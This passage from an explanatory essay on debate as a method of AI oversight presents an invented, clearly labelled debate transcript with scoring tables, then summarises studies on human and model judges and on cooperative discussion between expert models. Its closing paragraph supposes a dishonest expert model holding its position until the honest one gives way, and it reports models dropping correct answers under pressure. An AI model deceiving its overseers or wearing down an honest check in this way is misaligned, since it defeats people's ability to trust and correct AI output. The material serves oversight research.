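Flags that share a cause can be weaker evidence of dishonesty than independent ones. Two independent flags at the original rates would raise the chance of dishonesty from 50% to 90%. But if a debater misquotes the audit twice because it copies carelessly, the second misquote adds little evidence of dishonesty.

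### An invented transcript

This transcript is invented. Alice and Bob can both read a record containing the hospitals' figures and the safety audit. The judge sees only the debaters' speeches and a note from the software on whether each quotation matches the record.

Alice begins: "Hospital A is safer. Each hospital treated 1,000 patients. At A, 38 died. At B, 91 died."

Bob replies: "Hospital B is safer. It has the lower death rate among both mild and severe cases, but it treats far more severe cases. The audit says that A 'has failed the standard every year since 2019'. Which hospital would Alice choose for a severely ill patient?" The software marks his quotation as unverified because it accurately paraphrases the audit instead of using its exact words.

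Alice ignores the question and accuses Bob: "Bob has invented the difference in severity. The record does not divide patients by how ill they were. It shows 38 deaths at A and 91 at B."

Bob answers in 61 words, 11 over the limit: "The record reads: 'Hospital A: 20 deaths in 100 severe cases' and 'Hospital B: 90 deaths in 900 severe cases.' That is 20% against 10%. I misquoted the audit. Its words are: 'Hospital A met the safety standard in 2019 but has failed it every year since.' Alice has not said which hospital she would choose for a severely ill patient." All three quotations pass the check.

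Alice closes without answering the question or withdrawing the accusation: "Hospital A had 53 fewer deaths. For patients, that is the difference that matters."

With the costs from the earlier table, the winner depends on the verdict rule:

| Verdict rule | Alice | Bob | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest points lost, with no credit for corrections | Loses 2 | Loses 2.55 | Alice |
| Fewest points lost, with credit for corrections | Loses 2 | Loses 0.55 | Bob |
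| Correct answer | Defends A | Defends B | Bob |

Alice wins under the first rule because Bob loses 2 points for a copying error that did not change the meaning. If the penalty for a misquotation were only 1 point, Bob would win even without credit for his correction. A scorecard can therefore produce the wrong winner because of an untested penalty.

Bob wins under the last rule only if the judge understands why severity matters. A judge who compared only 38 deaths with 91 would choose Alice. Her unanswered question and false accusation could be valuable evidence for that judge. Suppose dishonest debaters make false accusations three times as often as honest ones and leave questions unanswered twice as often, while corrected misquotations and overlong speeches are equally common in both groups. If the defects are independent, the odds are six to one that Alice is the dishonest debater, or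 about 86%.

The way the word limit is enforced can affect other penalties. If the software had cut Bob's speech off after 50 words instead of deducting points, it would have removed his complaint about the unanswered question. Only Bob can raise that complaint under these criteria, so Alice would have escaped the penalty.

### Checklists for judges

There is little evidence that a checklist makes judges of AI debates more accurate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes checklists, explicit decision criteria and training as proposed remedies for bias in human judgement, but its experiment did not test them. The paper also notes that even trained judges rely too much on early information, show hindsight bias and make statistical errors.

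The long instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* amounted to a detailed checklist, yet the six model judges often disagreed. They split in 80% of the debates on limiting individual shareholdings in social media companies, the motion they disagreed about most, and in 50% of those on regulating space activities. In a preliminary test with six sample debates, a panel was more reliable than a single judge.

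Researchers could test whether a checklist helps by giving it to a random half of the judges and having all of them judge the same debates, on questions with known answers. They would need to count wrongful penalties as well as correct verdicts, because a checklist could help judges notice more defects but also make them harsher on the honest side.

### People and models as judges

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues tested both human and model judges on the same topics. It involved 507 people across five experiments, and more than 75,000 verdicts from models.

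| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Debate helped people more than it helped any of these models, but every model except Gemma was still more accurate than people afterwards. The larger models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, so they had less room to improve. The drop in accuracy for Gemma, a small open model, is more worrying, because debate is supposed to help judges that are much weaker than the debaters.

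To give the models more to learn, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to start with a true or false general belief about each topic. With these instructions, the five larger models started with accuracy between 50% and 54%. Debate raised accuracy significantly for GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%), but not for the other three.

This condition may partly measure how closely a model follows instructions. When told to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before debate and 8.1% afterwards. When told to hold a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The debate moved it further towards whichever belief it had been given. A person who actually holds a false belief may respond differently.

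In the same study, majority votes by panels of human judges were correct 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The researchers calculated these votes from verdicts they had already collected. When people discussed the debate before giving a final verdict, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

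Discussion sometimes made model panels less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels without a consensus requirement, a copy in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7%). But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

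Panel members should therefore usually record their verdicts separately. Developers could have them record penalties separately too, so that a judge who wrongly flags an honest debater cannot persuade the others before they have checked the evidence.

### Experts who try to agree

Developers could also make many penalties unnecessary by having the models collaborate instead of compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two expert models try to resolve their disagreement, with a weaker model as judge. After each exchange, each expert looked for the premise or step causing the disagreement, then either kept its answer or adopted the other expert's. The discussion ended when the experts agreed or after five turns, and the judge then read the transcript and gave a final answer.

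An expert lost nothing by changing its answer, unlike a debater in the 2018 game. In the debates used for comparison, the experts had to defend their original answers throughout. In a third arrangement, each expert wrote its advice without seeing the other's.

The questions came from three difficult multiple-choice tests. The researchers kept 620 on which the experts had disagreed and exactly one of them was right. They used two pairs of experts, with GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B as judges, and averaged accuracy across the tests and judges:

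| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate advice | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the stronger expert | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Cooperative discussion beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, test and judge. But debate was a weak competitor, since one of the two answers was always right and a coin flip would have picked it half the time. Always accepting the stronger expert's first answer would have done slightly better than cooperative discussion on average, although not with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

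The judge contributed little to the cooperative result. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. When both experts settled on the wrong answer, the judge almost never rejected it, a problem Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

Stronger judges made better use of debate. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judges did 6.3 percentage points better with cooperative discussion than with debate. The two stronger groups did better with debate, by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

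Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They argue that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten both debate and cooperative discussion. But cooperation also weakens debate's main defence, an opponent with a reason to keep objecting. A dishonest expert could hold its position until the honest one gave way. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded decisions, and in 36% it abandoned a right answer for a wrong one.
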